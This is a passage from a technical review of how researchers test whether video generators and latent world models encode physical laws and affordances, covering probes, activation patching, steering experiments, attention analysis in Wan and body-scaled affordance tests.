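| 0.6 s | 0.80 m | 1.40 m | 0.80 m |

Without the brick, the ball should come out from behind the box at frame 39 instead of frame 56. If the probe's reading changes but the ball still comes out at frame 56, the encoded speed had no effect on the motion. If the ball jumps ahead at once and then continues at its old speed, the edit changed its position, not its velocity. Adding the brick makes the test stricter, because a model that has only learned "more speed means further along" would send the ball through the brick.

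### Why joint denoising makes the test hard

Joint denoising refines all frames together, so an edit to one frame can affect the others and be affected by them. If a researcher raises a ball's velocity only in the tokens for frame 30, the neighbouring frames still show a slow ball and may cancel the edit. The change may also spread backwards, so that the ball rolls faster from the start.

A model with good physics could fail the test this way. Suppose it uses the earlier recoding, which stores a starting position, one velocity for the whole clip and the frame number. Raising the stored velocity to 1.5 metres per second at frame 30 puts the ball at −0.10 + 1.7 × 1.5 = 2.45 metres half a second later, 1.7 seconds into the clip, instead of at 0.75 metres. The ball shifts by 1.7 metres rather than the 0.5 metres expected from a change at frame 30, because the edit changes the velocity for the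 whole clip.

Generators that work in chunks are easier to test. *BiWM* (2026) explains that a causal generator freezes its record of earlier frames, so later frames can read it but not change it. BiWM itself instead revises its representation of earlier frames with each new chunk. With a causal generator, a researcher could edit the record of the last finished frame and measure the motion in the next chunk. With the chained passes of Tian and colleagues, a researcher could redraw the trail behind the ball to show a higher velocity and measure how far the ball travels in the next pass.

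In the closest existing experiment on large video generators, Kneifl and colleagues pushed activations towards rightward motion and counted how often a ball that would have rolled left went right instead. This count can't show whether the ball travelled the distance its new velocity implies.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a learned law using an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained model generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. The probe does not read the model's activations. A model that has learned the right state should generalise in terms of that state.

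Suppose a model has learned sequences of moves along a line with five positions, always starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
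4. Repeat with new labels, for 100 copies in all.

The R-IB score measures how consistently the copies give the same label to sequences that end in the same state, and the D-IB score measures how well they separate sequences that end in different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model must score well on both, because copies that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect R-IB.

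A transformer trained on the five-position line always predicted a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. On the board game Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The copies were worse at separating boards with the same legal next moves (0.46) than boards with different ones (0.63). The model seems to have learned mainly what it needed to predict the next move.

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays put.

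They then made 100 small datasets in which the label was a weighted sum of a planet's state, which includes its position, velocity and mass. Because these labels are continuous, they measured how similar a copy's predictions were for two inputs:

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j))^2\big]$$

Here $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. The paper also computed this quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the transformer generalised from the state, its values would match the oracle's. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

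The best-known result concerns gravity. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. The correct law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. In five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, including

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

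With an oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

### Objections and replies

This oracle had no law of motion either. It received the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled examples. Passing the probe would therefore show that a model learns new tasks in terms of the state, not that it has a transition function. A failure shows that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't get the network to use the state for a new task, although it may still use the state for the task it was originally trained on.

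Using force as the new task causes another problem. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so even a perfect Newtonian model couldn't work out the size of the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits should reveal both masses. The formula recovered from that model was still wrong ($F \propto m_1/e^r$), so missing information about mass can't fully explain the error.

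The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects that a 109-million-parameter transformer isn't what people normally mean by a "foundation model". Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 points, and most of their predictions for the other points were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have learned Newton's law and still failed to apply it here.

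It is also unclear whether the probe's scores predict anything useful. Vafa and colleagues write that models with better scores transfer better to new Othello tasks, but their tables suggest otherwise. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy at judging which colour has more pieces from 75% to 96%, yet its R-IB barely changed and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The paper reports the correlations between scores and transfer without their signs. Two of them, recomputed from the published figures, have the same sizes but are negative, largely because one untrained network had a very high D-IB and transferred badly.

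The most detailed reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Their transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens stood for nearby places. It learned this too imprecisely to compute distances and forces, with a probe $R^2$ of 0.86.

Liu and colleagues instead trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to past positions to make the models more robust to their own errors. What a model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. In models that used 100, probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). In models that used only two, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

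The reading of the force in the two-position model is less impressive than it looks. The planet's acceleration is approximately

$$\frac{r_{t+1}-2r_t+r_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

The force is a weighted sum of the two positions the model receives and the third it predicts, so a linear probe may be able to recover the force from any model that predicts the third position accurately.

The 100-position model is more relevant to video generators, which can also draw on many frames at once. Like the version of the ball that stores a starting position and one velocity, it uses a description that stays the same throughout the motion, in this case the ellipse the planet follows. It also predicted orbits more accurately over long periods than the two-position model. Training for accurate prediction therefore doesn't necessarily favour a law that works from one moment to the next.

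### Rules that work for only one step

Even a model trained to predict each state from the previous one may not learn a rule it can apply repeatedly. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) tested this in artificial worlds with 1,024 states. In one of them, "left" and "right" always undo each other, so a model that has seen "left" lead from state 2 to state 1 should be able to infer that "right" leads from 1 to 2.

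When the models could see every intermediate state during training, they got under 1% of such unseen moves right. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, the models averaged 96% across three kinds of rule. The gap was smaller in models that predicted views of scanned homes, which scored 13% with the intermediate states visible and 66% with them hidden.

They explain the difference with a linear model that represents state $s$ as a vector $x_s$, applies a matrix $M_a$ for action $a$, and reads out the next state with a matrix $U$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

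$$(UG^{-1})(GM_a)\,x_s = UM_a x_s$$

Both versions make the same one-step predictions, but the vector for the predicted state is $GM_ax_s$ in one and $M_ax_s$ in the other. One-step training doesn't make this vector match the one the model uses when the same state is an input, so applying the rule a second time may fail. Hiding the intermediate states forces the model to chain its own steps, which makes the two vectors more likely to match.

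Joint denoising also hides much of the intermediate frames at high noise levels, so it might have a similar benefit. These experiments can't establish that, since they didn't involve denoising.

### Evidence from latent world models

Models built for control are much easier to test because most of them have an explicit state and transition function. Unlike video generators such as Wan or Sora, these models are small and predict the results of an agent's actions in one simulated task or game.

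Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test a model's law of change with latent rollout consistency (LRC). They run the transition function forward for several steps without new observations, then use $R^2$ to compare the result with the state the encoder computes from the actual observations. To show that probes can miss errors in the law, they gave a planner the true state of a pole balanced on a cart and added noise only to the transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly ($R^2=1$), but LRC and task reward fell.

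They then tested three trained models: DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a JEPA model. TD-MPC2 could control the cart well from images, although its LRC ten steps ahead was only 30%, compared with 97% when it received the true state as input. Its policy and value networks compensated for a poor transition function. When TD-MPC2 planned with the transition function alone, reward dropped sharply on the cart and on a pendulum.

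Some of this failure comes from how the models represent the state rather than how they represent its law of change. Probes read velocities less accurately than positions, and supplying the true velocity at the start raised TD-MPC2's LRC from 30% to 81%. Supplying it didn't help DreamerV3, and raised LeWM's reward only from 151 to 178, far below the 757 LeWM reached with the true state as input.

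In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found an even larger gap between what probes can read from a model and how well it plans. They trained four versions of LeWM for one pass through the data on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a block into place. They also trained three of the versions to predict actions or other quantities. The ranking score in the table is the correlation between the model's ranking of random plans and their true ranking.

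| Version | Probe $R^2$ for state | Ranking score | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49% |
| Also predicts the action between two states | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Also predicts actions, reward and value | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71% |
| DA-LeWM: also predicts the action between two states and the action towards a goal | 0.90 | 0.41 | 93% |

Probe scores for the state, the action and the action towards a goal differed by no more than 0.03 across the four versions, so they couldn't have predicted which one would succeed. The weaker versions may still have learned the law of change. The planner picks the plan whose predicted end state is closest to the goal in the model's internal space, so it can choose badly even when both the state and the transition function are accurate. The ranking score doesn't fully predict success either, since three versions have nearly the same score but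 succeed between 64% and 93% of the time.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the gap may be due to chance. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM scored 98.7%, only 2.7 percentage points above the published result of 96% for LeWM.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) studied DIAMOND and IRIS, two models that predict frames of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. DIAMOND generates frames by denoising, so it is the closer of the two to a video generator. Linear probes could read the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an $R^2$ of 0.81 in DIAMOND and 0.85 in IRIS. But probes on the component of IRIS that turns frames into tokens already reached 0.83, so the network that predicts the next frame added very little.

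Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probe directions and found that larger shifts changed its predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. The test measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved to the right place. Large shifts in many other directions would probably change the predictions too.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether changing a model's internal state would correctly change where it predicted objects would go. Their model predicts the motion of two discs that move and collide in a box. It has an internal state of 192 numbers and receives positions and velocities as numbers, not images. They changed the internal state once, to represent a different velocity for one disc, and let the model run for 12 steps without further input. The predicted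 motion matched a simulation with the new velocity closely enough to meet criteria they had set in advance.

The edit needed only four dimensions, and the same method worked for changing both components of a disc's velocity together. But the model's training included examples with sudden velocity changes, so the result doesn't show that a model would learn the same rule from ordinary prediction. Edits to a disc's position failed the controls for specificity. So even in a small model that receives the state directly, the edit test can succeed for one variable and fail for another.

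## Whether the model uses what probes can read

Probes leave a model's output unchanged, so they can't show whether the quantities they read affect the video. Suppose a generator's training videos contain only slow red balls and fast blue ones. One of its layers might hold two numbers for a rolling ball: $h_1$, its speed as measured from earlier frames, and $h_2$, the usual speed of a ball of that colour. On ordinary clips the two agree, and a probe can read the speed from either. But the later layers might place the ball using only the second:

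$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.04\,(0\cdot h_1 + 1\cdot h_2)$$

Raising $h_1$ from 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second changes the output of a probe that relies on $h_1$, but the ball still moves 0.02 metres per frame. Raising $h_2$ by the same amount triples the ball's speed.

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in language models. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites evidence that probes can recover linguistic properties that a model never needed for its task. It therefore tests how much the information influences the model's behaviour rather than how well a probe can extract it.

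### Corrupting, swapping and steering

The least selective intervention is to add noise to a block's output or set it to zero. If the ball's motion gets worse, later layers relied on something in that output. But both methods damage all the information in the output, so the result doesn't show which part those layers relied on.

A narrower version removes only the information that a probe can read. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), this edit must be complete, meaning it removes all of the target property, and selective, meaning it leaves unrelated information intact. The two requirements conflict. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may cause more unintended damage, which makes it hard to attribute any change in behaviour to the loss of the target property.

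Activation patching swaps activations between two runs that differ in one respect, such as a slow ball and a fast one. If $M$ is the ball's speed in the finished video, the effect of a layer is

$$M(\text{slow run with that layer's activations from the fast run}) - M(\text{slow run})$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removing information tests what happens without it, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching takes a lot of compute because each layer and position needs its own run, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes. With a video generator, each run has to generate a new video.

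The effect of a swap also depends on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested a vision transformer trained to count objects. Copying a second object's activations into a run with one object changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the first object's activations from a one-object run into a two-object run changed the answer from 2 to 1, apparently because the first object's tokens by then contained information about the rest of the image.

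Steering pushes activations along a chosen direction, usually a probe's weights, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Each method needs its own controls:

| Intervention | What can mislead | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a block | Any damage may spoil the motion | Equal noise in other blocks; separate measures of motion and picture quality |
| Removing one quantity | The edit removes too little or too much | New probes for the removed quantity and for others; removal of a random part of equal size |
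| Swapping activations | The runs differ in more than one respect | Closely matched runs; swaps in both directions; swaps between runs with the same value |
| Steering | A strong push breaks the video | The opposite direction; random directions of equal size; several strengths |

### Corrupting one block of Wan at a time

Esmati and colleagues corrupted each of the 30 blocks of the small version of Wan in turn. They took 180 physically possible scenes and regenerated each one from the noise that reverse sampling had recovered, adding fresh noise to one block's output at every denoising step:

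$$\tilde{h} = h + 0.5\,\sigma(h)\,\epsilon$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the standard deviation of the numbers in each token and $\epsilon$ is random noise, so the added noise has a quarter of the activations' variance. Reverse sampling then ran on the new video, and a plausibility probe scored the resulting activations. "Surprise" is the probe's score for "impossible" minus its score for "possible". A block's influence is how much surprise rises when noise corrupts that block.

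Influence peaked around blocks 3–5, well before block 22, where plausibility was easiest to read. In CogVideoX the first few blocks had the most influence, and in LTX the early and late blocks had more influence than the middle ones. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and passes it on, but that it becomes easy to read only later.

A simpler explanation for Wan's early peak is that noise in block 4 passes through 25 more blocks, which can amplify it, while noise in block 22 passes through only seven. Early corruption might therefore do more damage to everything, including colour and sharpness. The reported results cover only plausibility, so they can't show that early blocks are especially important for physics.

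The way Esmati and colleagues scored the videos is a bigger weakness. Their probe learned to separate possible from impossible events in clean benchmark clips, but a video generated with a corrupted block may flicker or smear. The probe could classify it as impossible because it looks unfamiliar, even if every object moves correctly. This concern is realistic because Tang and colleagues found that their plausibility probe relied partly on the style of each generator. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probe's bias. Tracking the objects, or asking people to rate the videos without knowing which block was corrupted, would avoid the problem.

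### Steering a rolling ball

Kneifl and colleagues measured how steering changed the finished video. They gave three image-to-video generators a neutral prompt in which a ball rolls out through "the left or right edge of the frame". They selected 52 random seeds (numbers that fix the starting noise) for which the ball rolled left, and generated those videos again while pushing the activations of one block toward "right".

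The push lasted for the first 10 of 40 denoising steps. It rotated each token's activations about a quarter of the way towards the probe's direction for that token. An object-recognition model tracked the ball, and a program classified its motion as left, right or unclear.

| Intervention and result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
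| Prompt asks for right: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Push left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push left: ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

(Three of these figures, 45%, 30% and 1.7%, aren't possible with exactly 52 seeds. They would fit 60.)

The probe's direction has an effect, because pushing one way often reversed the ball and pushing the other way never did. In CogVideoX and Open-Sora, pushing along it also worked far better than the prompt. In Wan, the lead over the prompt is 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so it could be due to chance.

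A push to the left should not affect a ball already rolling left. In the last row of the table, however, two thirds of these Open-Sora videos no longer had a clear direction of motion, so the push must have disrupted many of them. A random push of the same size would show how often disruption alone sends the ball right. The leftward push can't show this, because it also favours leftward motion.

It is also unclear what the push changed. The steering probe has a separate set of weights for each token, about 168 million in total for Wan, fitted to at most 200 clips. In clips of balls rolling right, the ball tends to be further right in later frames, so these weights can encode where the ball appears as well as how it moves. Pushing along them might place a ball on the right late in the clip, and the network could then fill in a path that leads there. The ball would reverse even if the network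 never used a velocity. One could check this by steering only the early time slots and seeing whether the ball keeps rolling right in the later ones.

Kneifl and colleagues could steer only the direction of motion. For speed, gravity and the other quantities, the probes that worked read an average over many tokens, and probes with separate weights for each token failed because there were too few clips. Adding the same averaged vector to every token didn't work even for left and right. Small additions had no clear effect, and large ones made the video incoherent before the ball turned around.

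They explain that the ball occupies only a few tokens, so averaging keeps about 3% of the signal, and a stronger push mostly disturbs the background. This failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the generators use speed or gravity. Pushing only the tokens at the ball might work better, but researchers would have to track the ball during generation, while it is still forming out of noise.

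### Concept vectors in a video encoder

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) steered judgements of plausibility instead of motion. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a probe for some concept, scaled to length 1. Alam trained a probe on IntPhys clips at layer 5 of a 12-layer VideoMAE, where it reached 70% accuracy. Adding 5 times its vector to every token raised the average probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.000, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to about zero.

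At layer 5 this result follows from algebra. If $f$ is the average activation, $w$ the probe's weights and $\alpha$ the multiple, the steered score is

$$w^\top\!\left(f+\alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)+b = w^\top f+b+\alpha\lVert w\rVert$$

A large enough $\alpha$ makes the probe call any clip impossible, whatever the encoder does with the information.

Alam also added the vector at each of the other layers. Adding it at layers 0–5 changed the probe's output, but adding it at layers 6–11 had no effect. The probe reads layer 5, which later layers can't affect, so adding the vector at layers 6–11 would have had no effect wherever the encoder represents physics. The difference therefore doesn't support Alam's claim that the physics representation is localised in layers 0–5.

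A better test would measure something later in the model's computation, such as the pixels that VideoMAE's decoder predicts, which Alam suggests as future work. Joseph and colleagues' many-dimensional steering of V-JEPA 2 has the same limitation.

### When colour overrides motion

A generator can get physics wrong even when probes can read physics from its activations. The most basic reason is that most probing studies give it a noisy clip that already contains the correct motion, whereas it has to produce the motion itself when it generates a video. It may be able to infer gravity from a ball's path without being able to produce a path that obeys gravity.

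Some failures occur even when the input shows the correct motion. *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained generators with 488 million parameters on videos of a mass bouncing on a spring. Red masses always moved slowly (2.1–2.9 seconds per cycle) and blue ones quickly (1.0–1.2 seconds). The paper then tested the models by having them continue videos from eight frames that broke this pairing, such as frames of a fast red mass.

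In 67 of 192 such tests across three models, the mass switched to the speed that went with its colour. When the researchers changed only the colour to an ambiguous purple in those 67 cases, the mass kept its original speed in 50. The models could therefore usually measure the speed from those eight frames, but a strong colour cue overrode it. Kang and colleagues likewise found that colour took priority over velocity in their small generators.

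Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tried to restore the correct speed by editing the model's activations. They ran the model on the same motion in the matching colour and in the wrong colour, then added the difference in activations to the wrong-colour run. They edited only the tokens of the frames the model had been given. In 92% of held-out cases, the edit closed between 75% and 125% of the gap between the wrong-colour video's speed and the matching video's speed. A four-dimensional edit, predicted from the mass's position and velocity and the desired speed, worked in 86%. A similar edit worked in a version of Wan adapted to the same task.

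They conclude that the correct motion remains available inside the model. The edit is weaker evidence for this than the purple masses, because the two runs differed only in colour. Adding the difference between them may make the network treat a red mass as blue and then apply "blue is fast" without using the motion it was shown. The edits did shift the colour of the generated mass towards blue. Position and velocity would help predict the edit in either case, since they determine which tokens contain the coloured mass.

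In the adapted Wan, the edit stopped having an effect between blocks 12 and 13, presumably because attention had by then copied the information into the tokens of future frames. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that a signal for the correct motion remains measurable in deeper blocks, but they measured it in runs where an earlier edit had already added it.

Which cue the model follows depends partly on the order of training. Wan followed the observed motion in 9.4% of the conflicting tests when trained directly on the coloured masses, and in 80.5% when trained first on grey masses of both speeds and then on the same coloured videos. A generator can therefore learn a rule from motion and still not use it if a more visible cue usually predicts the same outcome.

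### Attention that fixes the path too early

Ordinary prompts rarely contain such a direct conflict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, looked for another cause in the small text-to-video version of Wan, mainly using a prompt about a basketball that falls and bounces. They examined its attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. In the first few denoising steps, the heads that connect video to text linked the word "basketball" to several possible places in each frame. By about step 5 of 50, only one place remained in each frame, and together these places formed the ball's path.

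The researchers then set the output of selected heads to zero. The ball's path in the videos collapsed when they removed a small group of heads that traced it and had high estimated causal influence. Other heads' attention maps traced the path just as visibly, but these heads had low estimated influence, and removing them hardly changed the motion.

The competition between places happens in self-attention, where video tokens exchange information with each other. Wan marks each token's position with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of the token's vectors by an angle proportional to its position. For two otherwise identical parts a distance $\Delta p$ apart, the strength of the match is proportional to

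$$\cos(\theta\,\Delta p)$$

where $\theta$ sets how fast the angle grows. Averaged over the many values of $\theta$ in a head, the match tends to weaken with distance, so tokens attend mostly to nearby places, including the same place in other frames.

In one failed video, the ball stopped in mid-air. At step 2, the strongest candidate for the ball's position in frame 14 of the latent was a low one. By step 3, the ball's position in frame 10 had settled higher, which strengthened a nearby candidate in frame 14. That higher candidate overtook the lower one by 0.33 to 0.21 on the study's measure of mutual attention. On this account, the higher position prevailed in frame 14 because it was close to the one already chosen in frame 10, even though a moving ball should have been somewhere else by then.

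Li and colleagues weakened this preference by multiplying $\theta$ by 0.7 for height and width during the first five steps. If the original angle between two tokens is 60°, the match rises from $\cos 60° = 0.50$ to $\cos 42° = 0.74$. They generated videos for 343 prompts from the VideoPhy benchmark, and people rated them without knowing which version had made each one.

| Version of Wan | Videos rated physically plausible |
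|---|---|
| Original | 29.5% |
| Changed position encoding | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuned on videos of physical events | 35.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with changed position encoding | 42.0% |
| More detailed prompts | 44.3% |
| More detailed prompts and changed position encoding | 58.9% |

The change in the second row needed no training, so the original network must have been able to generate better motion than it usually did. This is good evidence that some violations of physics come from how the network settles on a path rather than from missing knowledge. But about 60% of the videos were still implausible, and more detailed prompts alone helped more than this change did. Adding the change to the fine-tuned model gained 6.4 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, so the gain could be chance.

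The ratings also don't confirm the explanation in detail. If the problem is that attention favours nearby places, the change should help most when objects move far. Li and colleagues argue that it does, because scenes with solid objects contain larger movements. However, the untrained change gained 8 points for solids interacting with solids, barely more than the 7 for fluids with fluids. The largest gain, 17 points, was for solids with fluids.

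When they let training set each head's factor, about half the factors fell below 1 and half rose above it, and the physics didn't noticeably improve. They suggest that motion is too small a part of what the model has to predict for the loss to correct this flaw, just as a lost ball changes only a tiny part of the picture.

The studies disagree about when the motion becomes fixed. Li and colleagues report that the first tenth of denoising determines it, and Kneifl and colleagues reversed a ball's direction by steering only the first quarter. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that edits failed when confined to the early steps but worked when applied to the late steps or to all of them. Their model receives the original coloured frames again at every step, so the colour cue may cancel an early edit.

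### Changing a ball's mass

A stronger test would change one physical quantity inside the model and check whether the rest of the scene changes by the amount mechanics predicts. Mass is a good choice because it stays constant throughout a clip, so joint denoising can spread the edit across all frames without harming the test.

Suppose a ball of mass $m_1$ moves at speed $v$ and hits a stationary ball of mass $m_2$ head-on without losing energy. Conservation of momentum and energy gives their velocities afterwards:

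$$v_1' = \frac{m_1-m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v, \qquad v_2' = \frac{2m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,v$$

For an incoming speed of 0.12 metres per second, the predictions are:

| Mass of first ball relative to second | First ball afterwards | Second ball afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.04 m/s (bounces back) | 0.08 m/s |
| Equal | 0 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Double | 0.04 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

Researchers would generate a collision between equal balls, raise the encoded mass of the first, and measure both balls in the finished video. Nothing should change before contact.

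The existing probes for mass aren't suitable for this test. In Kneifl and colleagues' clips, mass follows from visible size, so an edit along their probe's direction might just make the ball bigger. The test needs balls that look identical but differ in mass, which an earlier collision could reveal. A generator that continues a given video could receive that collision as input, and the edit would then have to change the outcome of a second collision.

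It also makes sense to check first whether the generator responds to mass at all. In one example from *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), changing a barrel's mass should have altered its path and the side it settled on, but the generated motion hardly changed. If a model doesn't respond to a different mass in its input, we learn nothing new about its activations from a failed edit.

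Liu and Chen ran this kind of check before they edited velocities in their small two-disc model. They also compared each edit with no edit, a random edit of the same size, an edit to the wrong disc and an edit at the wrong time. Two of three newly trained models met all the criteria.

The same controls would work for mass. Doubling the second ball's mass should give the first row of the table instead of the third, and an edit that affects only the frames after the collision should change nothing. If doubling the first ball's mass sends the second off at 0.16 metres per second but the first still stops, the model links mass to how hard a ball hits without conserving momentum.

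## Affordances

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent. Whether a ball can be lifted, unlike its mass, depends on who is lifting it. The psychologist James Gibson invented the term, and in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979) he gives the example of a seat, which has to be flat, level, rigid and knee-high. Knee-high means something different for a child and an adult. Similarly, an object is graspable if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

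An adult can sit down on an ordinary chair with its seat 45 centimetres above the floor, but a toddler has to climb onto it. *The Embodiment of Architectural Experience* adds that babies might use a chair to hide under or to pull themselves up. A model that has learned only the chair's category, its shape and the action people most often film with it, which is sitting, would treat the adult and the toddler alike, because all three are the same whoever uses the chair. An object's category also doesn't limit what it affords. Gibson points out that one stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer.

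### Varying the body

Psychologists test for affordances by comparing people of different sizes in the same surroundings. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* describes a study in which William Warren asked short and tall people which steps they could climb. The tall people accepted higher steps, but the difference disappeared when Warren divided step height by leg length. Both groups judged a step climbable if it was lower than about 0.88 times their leg length.

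*Information Is Where You Find It* (Warren, 2021) describes another experiment, in which Warren and Suzanne Whang asked people to walk through gaps of different widths. Small and large people both began to turn their shoulders when the gap was narrower than 1.3 times their shoulder width. Someone with 40-centimetre shoulders should therefore walk straight through a 60-centimetre gap, while someone with 50-centimetre shoulders should turn. This would make a good test for a video generator, because software can measure shoulder angles in the clips.

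A generator asked for a toddler and a chair might show the toddler climbing simply because toddlers in its training videos often climb. Varying the seat height as well as the body would expose this. The table gives the ratio of seat height to leg length for an adult with 85-centimetre legs and a toddler with 35-centimetre legs (invented but realistic figures).

| Seat | Adult | Toddler |
|---|---|---|
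| Toddler's chair, 20 cm | 0.24, sits down | 0.57, sits down |
| Ordinary chair, 45 cm | 0.53, sits down | 1.29, climbs |
| Garden wall, 110 cm | 1.29, climbs | 3.14, can't get up |

A model that has learned "chairs are for sitting" gets the toddler on the ordinary chair wrong. One that has learned "toddlers climb" gets the toddler's chair wrong. (Warren's 0.88 is for stepping up, so researchers would have to measure the threshold for sitting separately.)

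Probing for an affordance has a problem of its own. If $h$ is the height of a step and $L$ is leg length, the step is climbable when

$$0.88L - h > 0$$

The left side is a weighted sum, so if a generator's activations encode the height and the leg length separately, a linear probe can compute the comparison even if the generator never does. A stronger test would be to change only the encoded leg length and check whether the person in the video starts to climb.

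No published study appears to have done this with a video generator, or even probed a generator's activations for affordances, so the existing evidence is less direct.

### Hammers, walnuts and treadmills

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists recognising affordances among the abilities of Google's Veo 3. The test was a single scene in which a pair of robot hands had to pick up a hammer "naturally like how a human would". The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, judged that Veo 3 succeeded in 6 of 12 videos. With so few videos, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

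Even with a larger sample, this would be weak evidence that the model represents affordances. The prompt names the action, so the model doesn't have to infer what the hammer is good for. The prompt also specifies the human way of doing it, which a model could copy from videos of people without representing what robot hands can do.

In a more revealing test, they prompted Veo 3 to show a person retrieving a walnut from an aquarium, without mentioning a tool. The person used a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but it passed through the glass in 10 of those 11. Veo 3 therefore usually generated a suitable kind of action but didn't keep the glass solid, even though the glass is why the action is necessary. The choice of a tool may not even come from the video model, because a language model rewrites the prompt first.

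In *Populate-A-Scene*, Shan, He and colleagues (2025) gave three other generators, CogVideoX, Runway Gen-3 and Luma Ray-2, a picture of an empty living room with a treadmill and asked for a girl exercising on it. All three placed her facing the wrong way and added a second treadmill. This is weak evidence about what the models represent, because it is one example and image-to-video models aren't usually trained to add a person to an empty room.

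### Where the action words point

Shan and colleagues also looked inside a generator, a 4-billion-parameter version of Meta's Movie Gen. In its cross-attention layers, each video token collects information from the words of the prompt. The weights are

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $Q$ comes from the video tokens, $K$ from the words, and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The column of $S$ for one word gives a heat map of the places that draw on it. For a woman holding the reins and riding a horse, the maps for "hold" and "ride" fell on the regions where those actions took place.

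They showed this result for the original model only in pictures, without a score. For a scored test, they fine-tuned the model to insert people into a scene. They took about 217,000 single-person training examples from stock videos, erased the person from a frame and trained the model to generate the original video from the empty scene. They then gave it 235 photographs without people, covering 24 actions, and compared its heat maps with hand-marked regions. The maps matched well enough to distinguish the seat of a bench from its legs. However, the fine-tuning had taught the model where people go in a scene, so this result can't show how much the original model had already learned.

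Attention maps would be weak evidence even without the fine-tuning. The softmax makes the weights at each place add up to 1 across the words, so "ride" can score highly at the saddle just because the other words matter less there. A high weight also doesn't show what information that place received or whether it affected the video. In the basketball study described earlier, some attention heads traced the ball's path clearly, but removing them hardly changed its motion.

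A video generator has to draw an action in the region where it happens, so the attention map for "ride" may highlight the saddle because the network is drawing a rider there. Shan and colleagues accept that the original model's maps seem to be a by-product of generating the video. In their fine-tuned model, the peaks moved from the contact region to the person's body as denoising went on, as one would expect if attention follows the drawing.

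More fundamentally, a heat map gives only a location. The adult and the toddler both use the seat of the chair, so a perfect map for "sit" could be the same for each.

### Shape and contact in image models

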